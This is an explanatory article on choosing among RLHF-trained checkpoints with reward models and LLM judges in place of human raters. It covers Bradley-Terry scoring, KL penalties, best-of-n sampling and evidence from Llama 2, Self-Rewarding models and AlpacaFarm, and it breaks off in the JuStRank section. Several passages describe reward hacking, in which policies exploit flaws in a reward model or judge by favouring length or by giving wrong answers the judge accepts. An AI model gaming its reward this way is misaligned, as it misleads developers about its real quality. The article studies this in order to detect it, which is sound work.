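# Choosing among RLHF-trained language models by simulated preferences instead of human raters

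## Checkpoints, reward models and simulated preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward that an engineer defined in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to preference-based reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from comparisons between behaviours and was introduced independently by two groups in 2011. Developers of chat assistants later adopted RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems it shaped.

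RLHF usually produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer must choose one to release or train further. Asking people to compare them all is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model (a network trained to score responses) or a judge (a language model prompted to compare or grade them) instead. A simulated preference is such a system's judgment, in place of a person's, of which of two responses is better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) used judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, showing them pairs of responses and accepting only "0" or "1" to indicate the better one.

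### From comparisons to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for RLHF on language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for the project and described its three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the SFT model so that its responses scored higher on the reward model.

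A ranking gives an order and no scores, so the second step needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y1 beats y0) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y0)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score the reward model gives to a response. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 wins about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made; the loss is the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so the absolute level of a score means nothing. (Ouyang's team shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.)

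The Bradley-Terry formula also implies that if raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give this example in *Preference learning made easy* and point out that real preferences need not follow the formula. A reward model fitted this way is also an imperfect substitute for human raters. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time.

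The third step treats the language model as a policy, meaning a rule π that gives a probability to each response y to a prompt x. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, which is a coefficient β times the KL distance. This distance measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the trained policy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For an unchanged policy, the distance is 0 nats. At 1 nat, the trained policy's typical response is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference.

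Without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, training would optimise only the reward score, which is just a proxy for what people want. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Wang and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages high-scoring gibberish, because it grows without limit if the policy starts to write text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability.

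Developers now choose among several algorithms for this step. Ouyang's team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the reward a partial response will eventually earn. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also drops the separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs.

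### Why training leaves many candidates

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a policy at one point of training, and a single pipeline produces many. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) evaluates 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think: one after SFT, one after DPO, 13 from the middle of reinforcement learning and the final release. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saved ten checkpoints per run and ran every setting with three random seeds. They describe cases where one checkpoint generalises well and the next generalises poorly, but their experiments cover only mathematics and models with a billion parameters or fewer.

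Trying different hyperparameter settings further multiplies the number of candidates. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes hyperparameter sweeps for both SFT and DPO on OLMo 2, an open model family, and reports that the models needed much higher learning rates than an existing recipe for Llama 3.1 had used. Even a grid of nine settings, with three seeds per setting and ten checkpoints per seed, produces 270 candidates.

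The choice among trained models can matter a great deal. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes over grids of learning rates and β values. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart (Elo is the Bradley-Terry scale in other units), so the best setting wins an estimated 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. The whole gain from DPO over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, and the worst settings scored below that checkpoint.

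Some of the spread between runs comes from the random seed, which fixes such things as the order of the training data and the starting values of newly added weights. Repeating a recipe with another seed therefore gives a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between such repeats was roughly twice the sampling error usually reported in evaluations. Mahadik and colleagues used one seed per setting, so seed differences may account for an unknown part of their 295 points.

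Training loss is available without extra work, but it is not enough to choose a checkpoint, for reasons that differ between training stages. In SFT, loss measures how well the model predicts one particular written answer, not how well it writes answers people like. Ouyang and colleagues saw validation loss get worse after one pass through the data, while reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes.

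DPO's loss is based on preferences, but its value depends on β, so losses from runs with different β can't be compared directly. Mahadik and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18 between low validation loss and good benchmark results. Even with β fixed, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. At the smallest size, the setting with the lowest loss did worst on chat benchmarks. Zhang and Ranganath help explain this by proving that a policy can improve on the DPO objective without winning more comparisons. They advise developers to choose DPO checkpoints by comparisons rather than by loss.

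The metric to monitor during PPO or GRPO training is the training reward, but a rising reward may mean either that the policy is improving or that it has learned to exploit the reward. Taking the last checkpoint doesn't settle which has happened, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that checkpoint's quality.

### Scoring the candidates

Selection, then, means a separate measurement. The developer takes K candidates and a set of m prompts, preferably ones that training did not use. Every candidate answers every prompt. A selector s scores the answers, and each candidate k receives the average

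S_k = (1/m) × [s(x1, y_k1) + … + s(xm, y_km)]

The candidate with the highest S_k wins. All the difficulty lies in s.

The most readily available selector is the reward model used to train the candidates, since it is already running. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to grasp implied meaning, takes a similar approach with a reward that comes from a judge. It saves a checkpoint at every optimiser step and selects the one that scores highest on held-out questions under the training reward.

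A developer can also keep one reward model out of training and use it only to score the trained models. In a 2022 study that Wang and colleagues summarise, Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against the first and scored them with the second. A single judge needs no preference data, only a prompt that describes a good response. A panel pools the verdicts of several judges, by majority or by average, in the hope that their errors differ. Mahadik and colleagues ran two judges and reported each separately, which checks the judges but doesn't pool their verdicts. All of these methods imitate human raters, who also disagree with one another. The contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed on 72.6% of comparisons.

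Judges and human raters usually compare two responses instead of scoring one, so most selection results are win-rates, the share of prompts on which the judge or rater prefers the candidate's response to a fixed reference model's. Ties usually count as half a win. InstructGPT's developers used their 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the reference because its quality was near the middle of the models they compared.

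Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for any score for a policy. For a single prompt and a single pair of responses, the score must rise with the probability that the policy's response wins. It must also weight each comparison by how often that prompt and those responses occur. They prove that only win-rate, or a version of it that applies an increasing function to each win probability, meets both requirements. Average reward meets them if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, because it then equals the average log-odds of winning plus a constant.

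That "give or take" matters in practice. Suppose a reward model compares checkpoints A and B with the same reference on four prompts. The table shows how far each response's score is above or below the reference's.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Prompt 2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Prompt 3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Prompt 4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Average reward difference | +0.125 | +0.875 |
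| Win-rate, counting prompts won | 75% | 50% |
| Win-rate, averaging Bradley-Terry probabilities | 53% | 64% |

Counting wins favours A, which beats the reference often but by small margins, while the other two scores favour B, which wins by large margins and loses by small ones. If the reward model's margins are accurate, scores from a large group of human raters would be close to those in the bottom row, since the raters would split almost evenly on A's narrow wins. So two developers with the same candidates and the same reward model can release different checkpoints because one rounds each comparison to a win or a loss.

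### Choosing a response and choosing a policy

Best-of-n sampling is a second use of selectors and is easy to confuse with the first. A model draws n responses to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but it behaves like a new policy that favours high reward more strongly as n grows. That makes it convenient for experiments, because raising n is enough to increase the optimization pressure on the reward model.

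Researchers often plot such experiments against KL distance, so they need the distance between best-of-n and the model it samples from. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which papers had for years given as its exact value. The limit is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even with many samples, best-of-n stays fairly close to the original model.

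Their simplest counterexample to the old equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2^n. The true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one. Long free-form answers meet this condition better than yes-or-no answers do.

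Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time when both are scored by the reward used for selection. Each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the single draw wins once in n + 1 times. For n = 4, the maximum win rate is 80%.

A selector can be poor at picking the best response to a given prompt, as best-of-n requires, and still be adequate for checkpoint selection, which requires picking the policy that is best on average over many prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this gap with a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, a correlation many teams would accept. But when used to pick the best of the four responses,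 the judge captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have brought.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, because both sets of scores were high on some prompts and low on others regardless of the response. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and the judge gave two responses the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. If four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge rates them equally, the user gets 0.74 on average instead of the 0.90 available from the best response.

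Whole policies are easier to compare than single responses. All candidates answer the same prompts, so an easy prompt raises every candidate's score without affecting the comparison, and random errors on single responses average out as the number of prompts grows. Landesberg therefore accepts that overall agreement can still be a fair test when the aim is to rank models. But adding prompts does not reduce an error that favours one policy on every prompt. A judge that scores long answers too highly will overrate the most long-winded checkpoint, and adding prompts will make that mistaken ranking look more certain.

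Whether a developer can leave the choice of model to simulated preferences depends on three questions. Does the simulated ranking match the one people would give? Does the selector share the errors of the reward used in training, so that it picks the checkpoint that best exploits them? And how much does a verdict from a reward model, a judge model or a person cost relative to its reliability?

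## How developers have selected checkpoints without human raters

A score is most trustworthy for choosing among checkpoints when they were not trained to raise it. After hundreds of updates to increase a reward, a high reward may show only that the training worked. Some developers have selected checkpoints using a score that was not used to train them. Others have reused the training reward and checked whether it still tracked human judgement.

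### Scores that training had not optimised

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's reward model to choose among supervised models, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained these models for 16 passes through answers written by contractors and chose the final one by its reward-model score on validation prompts. If they had used validation loss instead, they would have stopped after the first pass and missed the later gains in human ratings. The candidates had been trained only to imitate the contractors' answers, so they had not learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

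The reward model was also well suited to scoring the candidates because their text resembled its training data, which was mostly comparisons between responses by supervised policies. The team had split its prompts by user, so the training set contained no prompts from customers whose prompts were used for validation.

The team used the same score to choose its baselines. It fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions, and kept the highest-scoring checkpoint from each run. If anything, this favoured the baselines, because these were probably the checkpoints the contractors would like best, although the reward model had been trained on less text of this kind and may have scored it less accurately. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0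 model's 79% of the time.

A third baseline was plain GPT-3 with a prefix added to each prompt to encourage it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and proposed two prefixes, and the reward model's scores determined which of the four was used. With so few candidates, all written by people, a prefix was unlikely to win by exploiting an error in the score.

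Even a score that training did not optimize may not separate the candidates. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the context given to coding agents and was trained with supervised learning rather than RLHF. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out examples and found that their accuracy in choosing what to drop differed by no more than 3 points. Step 2,200 looked best on the metrics, but the developers released step 2,000, which was the only checkpoint to pass all four tests on real workloads. The final checkpoint got two of its compression levels in the wrong order.

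### Llama 2 and the training reward

Meta's Llama 2 project selected checkpoints using the same reward it was optimising. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which annotators compared responses in weekly batches, and the developers retrained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then trained a new chat model. They called the successive chat models RLHF-V1 to V5. Up to V4 they used rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on best-of-n responses, and after that they added PPO. Both methods train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

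In each round of training, the developers trained several variants and first compared their scores from the latest reward models, citing cost and speed. A PPO run of the 70-billion-parameter model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours, and waiting for human ratings of every variant would have slowed the cycle. Human raters evaluated only the major versions.

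The latest reward model must have been either the one the candidates were trained against or a close relative fitted to much of the same data, so it probably shared most of the training reward's errors. It was also least accurate on pairs that annotators found close in quality, and variants of one recipe often give similar responses. On Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Averaging over many prompts helps only if the errors don't tend to favour one variant.

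Touvron and colleagues knew the risk and used other checks alongside the reward score. To test the score's calibration, they asked three annotators to rate answers to a set of helpfulness and safety prompts on a 7-point scale, and found that the rewards broadly matched the ratings. This supports using the reward to grade single answers, although the reward model had learned only from comparisons. But a score that separates good answers from bad ones can still rank two close variants in the wrong order.

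They also trained a more general reward model on public preference datasets. If the policy had learned to exploit the in-house reward model, the general model's scores should have stopped rising with the in-house model's scores. They had seen no such divergence, and suggested that repeated updates to the models might be preventing it.

That is reassuring about Llama 2, but there are two reasons not to rely on it elsewhere. First, the in-house helpfulness model was trained partly on public preference data, so the two reward models probably shared some examples and some errors. Second, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text unlike its training data, so Meta kept collecting human comparisons of its newest models' responses, and its dataset eventually held over 1.4 million in-house comparisons. A developer who trains a reward model only once lacks this protection against falling accuracy.

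Llama 2-Chat's developers compared versions of their model with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts, using their own reward models and GPT-4, an outside model, as judges. The reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from V3 onwards. GPT-4, which was shown the two responses in random order, gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller lead, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

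Human raters found an even smaller lead. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, with three raters for each, the largest Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, or won about 53% excluding ties. The prompts differed between evaluations, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the lead shrank as the scorer became less closely tied to the training reward.

An inflated lead over ChatGPT does not prove that the developers chose the wrong variants. If the reward model overrated every variant by the same amount, the best one would still rank first. The ranking becomes unreliable when some variants exploit the reward more than others. Comparing the finished versions with ChatGPT cannot show whether a better variant was rejected earlier.

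GPT-4 was more independent than Meta's in-house models because the policy had not been trained to maximize its scores, but it matched the annotators' preferences less closely. On Meta's held-out comparisons, it agreed with the annotators 58.6% of the time for helpfulness and 58.1% for safety, compared with 63.2% and 64.5% for the in-house models trained for each purpose. Using both kinds of scorer was sensible, since a gap between their results is a warning sign.

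Human annotators provided a further check at almost no extra cost. In the next round of annotation, they compared responses from the new model and its predecessor to new prompts, so their ordinary work also showed whether the new model had got worse. However, the developer got this result only after choosing the model.

The developers also found, by reading the responses, that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, even though the models were improving overall. They had trained V3 only on samples from V2, and they addressed the problem by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions. An average reward over mixed prompts can easily rise while one skill declines, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the decline.

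### The training reward on new questions

*PragReST* varied the questions and kept the scorer fixed, whereas Meta varied the scorer. The judge that supplies the reward is an untrained copy of the model in training. It is given a question, a reference answer and the candidate's answer, and is asked whether the candidate's answer is correct. It accepts the answer if its probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by more than 0.8.

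The selection procedure has these steps:

1. Save a checkpoint at every step of the GRPO run.
2. Generate a fresh pool of questions and sample 100 for each of six kinds of inference, discarding any that also occur in the training data.
3. Let every checkpoint answer the same questions once, with no randomness in its sampling.
4. Count the answers that the judge accepts, using the same threshold as the training reward.
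5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest count, or the later one if two tie.

The developers then tested the chosen checkpoint on four benchmarks that shared no questions with the selection set.

Scoring checkpoints on new questions guards against choosing one that has memorised the training questions. Fixing the rule in advance stops the developers from picking a favourite by hand, and keeping the benchmarks out of the selection stops the developers from tuning to them. These precautions don't correct the judge's errors, so a policy that has learned to write wrong answers the judge accepts will get credit for them on new questions too.

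The judge did make such mistakes. Two of the authors labelled 100 answers by hand, and the judge's verdict matched their joint verdict on 80. They considered 22% of the answers it accepted to be incorrect, although they counted an answer as incorrect if either of them wanted to skip it. These errors can have done only limited damage, because three of the four benchmarks measure accuracy against fixed answers instead of using a judge.

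The benchmark results are better evidence about the method as a whole than about checkpoint selection. Over three runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, *PragReST* improved accuracy on those three benchmarks by an average of 4.9 points. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 4.3 of those points. The reinforcement learning stage, where the selection took place, added about 0.7 and slightly lowered the score on one benchmark. These results make it unlikely that the selected checkpoint was badly damaged, but they can't show that it was the best one.

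Nguyen and colleagues go further by reusing rewards from training, so they need no new scorer, questions or responses. For each checkpoint, they take the hardest samples (the hardest 3%, for example) from the last few training steps before it and average the rewards that the policy earned on them. Concentrating on hard samples helps to distinguish checkpoints that all do well on easy ones, but using too small a share makes the estimate unstable. The method is reasonable in mathematics, where the researchers tested it and where rewards can be based on known answers. With a learned reward model, it would favour the checkpoint that had best learned to exploit that model.

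Developers also need many fresh questions. *Compositional RL* (2026), which trains models to reason in collaboration, tests its policy every three steps on 16 development questions, with one attempt at each. Training stops after 25 tests without improvement, and the best-scoring checkpoint is then evaluated on the full test set. Each development question is worth 6.25 percentage points. If 26 equally good checkpoints each had an even chance of answering any question correctly, the highest score among them would still average about 12 out of 16 through luck alone. Using a separate test set keeps that luck out of the published result, but luck can still affect which checkpoint is chosen.

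### A judge from outside the training loop

Developers can also select checkpoints with a model that had no part in producing the reward. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used three different models for training, selection and testing. The policy, built on Llama 2 70B, provided its own training reward. It wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded them on a five-point scale, and the researchers then trained it with DPO to prefer its highest-graded response to its lowest. Two rounds of this turned the first model, M1, into M2 and then M3.

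To decide when to stop each run, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare the checkpoint's responses to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. GPT-4 then compared the finished models on 256 test prompts, judging each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts disagreed. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, and M3 won 47.7% of its comparisons with M2 and lost 12.5%.

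This arrangement removes the most direct form of circularity, because the policy had never trained on Claude 2's verdicts. But the models may still share weaknesses. Responses grew much longer from M1 to M3, and Yuan and colleagues warn that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. If the policy as its own grader, Claude 2 and GPT-4 all favoured longer answers, then all three stages would have rewarded length. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one would not reveal this, since a policy whose answers keep getting longer can win every comparison.

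The results on tests with fixed answers are a reason to take the worry seriously:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length, relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
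| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

The win rate as judged by GPT-4 doubled, while scores fell on three of these four benchmarks and stayed level on the fourth. Yuan and colleagues describe the benchmark results as roughly stable and point out that their training prompts had little to do with such tasks, which may well explain the lower scores. But a developer who looked only at GPT-4's verdicts would have seen steady progress and missed the declines.

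The human evidence is limited but favourable. The researchers rated responses to 50 of the test prompts without knowing which model had written them, with three raters for each pair. Like GPT-4, they found that later models had a larger advantage over the supervised baseline. This makes it less likely that the gains were wholly an artefact of the judges. The raters never compared checkpoints from the same run, so their ratings don't show whether Claude 2 stopped each run at the right one. The researchers also say that reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward, is possible and needs further study.

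### Benchmarks and human discretion in recent practice

Open developers have recently reported selecting checkpoints by their scores on a set of benchmarks, sometimes with a person making the final decision. Ai2, the research institute that develops the OLMo models, has also examined whether this practice leads developers to overfit their benchmarks. For *Tulu 3* (2024), its researchers held out a second set of benchmarks during development, then used it to evaluate the checkpoints behind their main design decisions. The final checkpoints had the best average score on both sets, so the decisions as a whole also worked on the held-out benchmarks.

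In reasoning and coding, however, the supervised checkpoints scored best on the development benchmarks, but later training stages still improved results on the harder benchmarks that the researchers had held out. This difference did not show in the averages. A developer who cared mainly about these two skills and trusted the development scores would have chosen too early a checkpoint.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the institute's next generation of models, followed a similar pattern for long-context training, which teaches a base model to handle long documents. It used one benchmark, RULER, to guide the recipe and kept another, HELMET, for testing the final checkpoints. The separation was incomplete because the two benchmarks share some tasks. These are generally the easier ones, on which models score almost perfectly, so they barely help distinguish checkpoints.

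Sometimes the developers averaged checkpoints instead of choosing one. They did this with the last three checkpoints at the end of long-context training for the 32-billion-parameter base model, which precedes any training on preferences. In an earlier stage, two separate runs had scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and a model with their averaged weights scored 69.7. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no similar gain in initial tests, so averaging is not a general substitute for selection. Developers must also still decide which checkpoints to average.

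A selection rule written in advance may be so strict that no checkpoint meets it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a rule that the developer of a small Tamil-first model set before the pilot runs. To qualify, a checkpoint had to stay within one point of an earlier checkpoint on translation in both directions, pass every question in two sets of probes (one on the model's identity and one on crises), and use tools at least as well as before. Among those that qualified, the rule would pick the earliest checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score.

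No checkpoint met all the conditions. The developers waived one identity question and chose step 700 under the rest of the rule. It made 16 exact tool calls to the earlier checkpoint's 14 and also did better on translation. On a manual reading, some old faults were gone but some new ones had appeared. In a later comparison on prompts kept sealed until then, step 700 met the planned standard against only one of its two opponents. The first author chose to release it anyway, and it still fails the identity question.

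## Whether simulated preferences rank policies as people do

How well simulated preferences agree with people on single responses needs to be measured separately from how well they agree on the ranking of policies, because random errors cancel out over many prompts but errors that favour one policy do not. A developer choosing a checkpoint needs agreement on the ranking.

### How errors on single comparisons change a win-rate

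Suppose people prefer policy A's response to policy B's on a share w of prompts. A selector matches the human verdict with probability a, whichever policy wrote the better response. It picks A when it is right about a prompt that A wins, and also when it is wrong about a prompt that A loses, so

apparent win-rate = wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

The selector's errors multiply A's lead by 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the selector agrees with people. If it agrees 65% of the time, 30% of the lead remains, so a true win-rate of 55% appears as 51.5%. A still comes out ahead, given enough prompts. But the number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 11 times (1/0.3²) as many comparisons as with perfectly reliable verdicts.

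All this assumes that the selector is equally accurate whether people prefer A's response or B's. If it isn't, a small bias can reverse the ranking. With 65% agreement in both cases, a true win rate of 53% for A appears as 50.9%. If the selector slightly favours B's style, so that it is right on 63% of the prompts A wins and 67% of the prompts B wins, A's win rate appears as 48.9%. Overall agreement is still 65%, so the agreement rate would not reveal the bias.

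A bias that affects every candidate equally may leave the ranking unchanged, as with Llama 2's inflated lead over ChatGPT. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) concludes that having the same bias for every candidate is enough to recover the ranking when scores have two levels, but not when they have three or more. For example, a judge might grade from 1 to 3 and mistake half of all 2s for 3s, whichever policy wrote them. A policy whose answers all deserve a 2 would then average 2.5. A better policy, with 40% of its answers deserving a 1 and 60% deserving a 3, would correctly average 2.2 and so rank second.

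Among real selectors, agreement with single votes is only loosely connected to agreement on rankings. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and judges on 16,038 votes covering 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. It measured how often each selector matched single votes, leaving out ties, and how well the selector's ranking of the 20 models matched the voters' ranking. The second measure was a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

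The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of votes, but its ranking of the language models correlated with the voters' ranking at 0.95. A simple baseline that favours longer responses matched more votes, 59.8%, but its ranking correlated at only 0.34. When voters preferred the shorter response, the baseline matched their choice only 6% of the time, so it consistently overrated wordy models. The reward model made more errors, but they must have largely cancelled out.

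### AlpacaFarm's ranking test

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, provides the best-known evidence that simulated preferences can replace human ones during development. The researchers wrote prompts for 13 simulated annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the examples they included, and two asked GPT-4 to favour long or short responses. The researchers shuffled the order of each pair of responses because simulated annotators tended to prefer the first.

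The 13 simulated annotators together agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time. A fourth person, whose vote was not counted in the majority, agreed with it 66% of the time. If neither's errors favor one model over the other, a developer needs only about 14% more simulated verdicts than verdicts from single people to detect the same lead. The factor of 11 above therefore comes mostly from disagreement among people, which affects single human votes too.

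For the human raters in this comparison, Dubois and colleagues hired the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own judgements more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one whose judgements matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which may have raised the measured agreement slightly.

For the ranking test, the researchers trained each method twice from the same supervised model. They trained one version on simulated preferences and evaluated it with simulated annotators, and trained the other on human preferences and evaluated it with human annotators. Both evaluations used 805 instructions from five public collections and measured win-rates against Davinci003. They also evaluated several existing models without retraining them.

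| System | Same model in both columns | Simulated win-rate | Human win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | yes | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | no | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | no | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n responses) | no | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | yes | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | yes | 36.7% | 44.3% |
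| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred responses) | no | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | yes | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B before fine-tuning | yes | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The simulated and human rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98. They differ only in the order of two adjacent pairs, with people ranking PPO above ChatGPT and the smaller SFT model above the larger one. Dubois and colleagues consider neither difference a major mistake, since they did not expect the larger SFT model to be much worse than the smaller one, or a 7-billion-parameter model to be much better than ChatGPT.

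Much of the 0.98 correlation comes from easy cases, since any sensible judge would put GPT-4 first and an untuned LLaMA last. Among only the models that the team trained, the reported correlation is 0.94, which is the value for six systems with one neighbouring pair swapped. Even that figure is fragile, because the simulated win-rates of the smaller SFT model and Binary FeedME differ by only 0.1 percentage points, or about one verdict in 805. Reversing their order would lower the correlation to 0.83. Their win-rates with human raters were clearly different, at 44.3% and 37.9%.

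Two of the six are plain supervised models that used no preferences. The simulation ranked the other four, which did use preferences, in the same order as people did. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match one time in 24, so this is respectable but limited evidence. The researchers also tested DPO, Quark and binary reward conditioning in simulation, but reported no human win-rates for them. They dropped Quark and binary reward conditioning because of poor results during development, so nobody knows whether people would have rejected them too.

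Simulation predicted the order of the systems better than it predicted how they compared with the reference model, Davinci003. PPO and best-of-1024 both lost to Davinci003 in simulation, but with human training and evaluation, PPO beat it and best-of-1024 was about level. A developer relying on simulation would have identified the best method but wrongly concluded that PPO had not overtaken Davinci003.

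The 0.98 is also evidence only about training methods, because people judged a PPO policy that the team had retrained on human labels, not the one the simulated annotators had judged. It supports using simulation to find that PPO beats expert iteration, then collecting human preferences and running PPO on them. Choosing a finished checkpoint skips that second step, which matters because people gave the PPO policy trained in simulation a win-rate of only 43%, slightly below the SFT model it started from.

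Dubois and colleagues warn that suitable hyperparameters differ between human and simulated preferences, so a method's settings may not carry over from one to the other. For PPO, they settled on a KL coefficient of 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the two reward models gave scores on different scales.

Six rows of the table offer a small test of choosing among finished models, because people and simulated annotators presumably judged the same model in each. The two rankings of these models also differ by a single swap, again giving a correlation of 0.94. But the models' human win-rates range from 6.5% to 69.8%, and the swapped pair, the two SFT models, is the only close one. Each win-rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither the human nor the simulated preference between those two is secure.

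The researchers also checked whether the choice of the 805 instructions affected the ranking. They took 200 instructions that real users had given to a public demo and found that simulated win-rates on them closely tracked those on the main set (r² = 0.97). This makes it less likely that the choice of prompts distorted the ranking. The check can't reveal bias in the simulated annotators, because they supplied both sets of win-rates.

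### Judges as rankers of finished models

Later studies held the models fixed and tested many judges on them, which is closer to what a developer does when selecting a checkpoint. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 48 judges to score the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult instructions. Eight judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each prompted in four ways: to give a score out of 100, to choose one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", to say yes or no to whether the response was good, and to compare the response with one from a fixed GPT-4 model. *JuStRank* then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking by Chatbot Arena users on hard English prompts.

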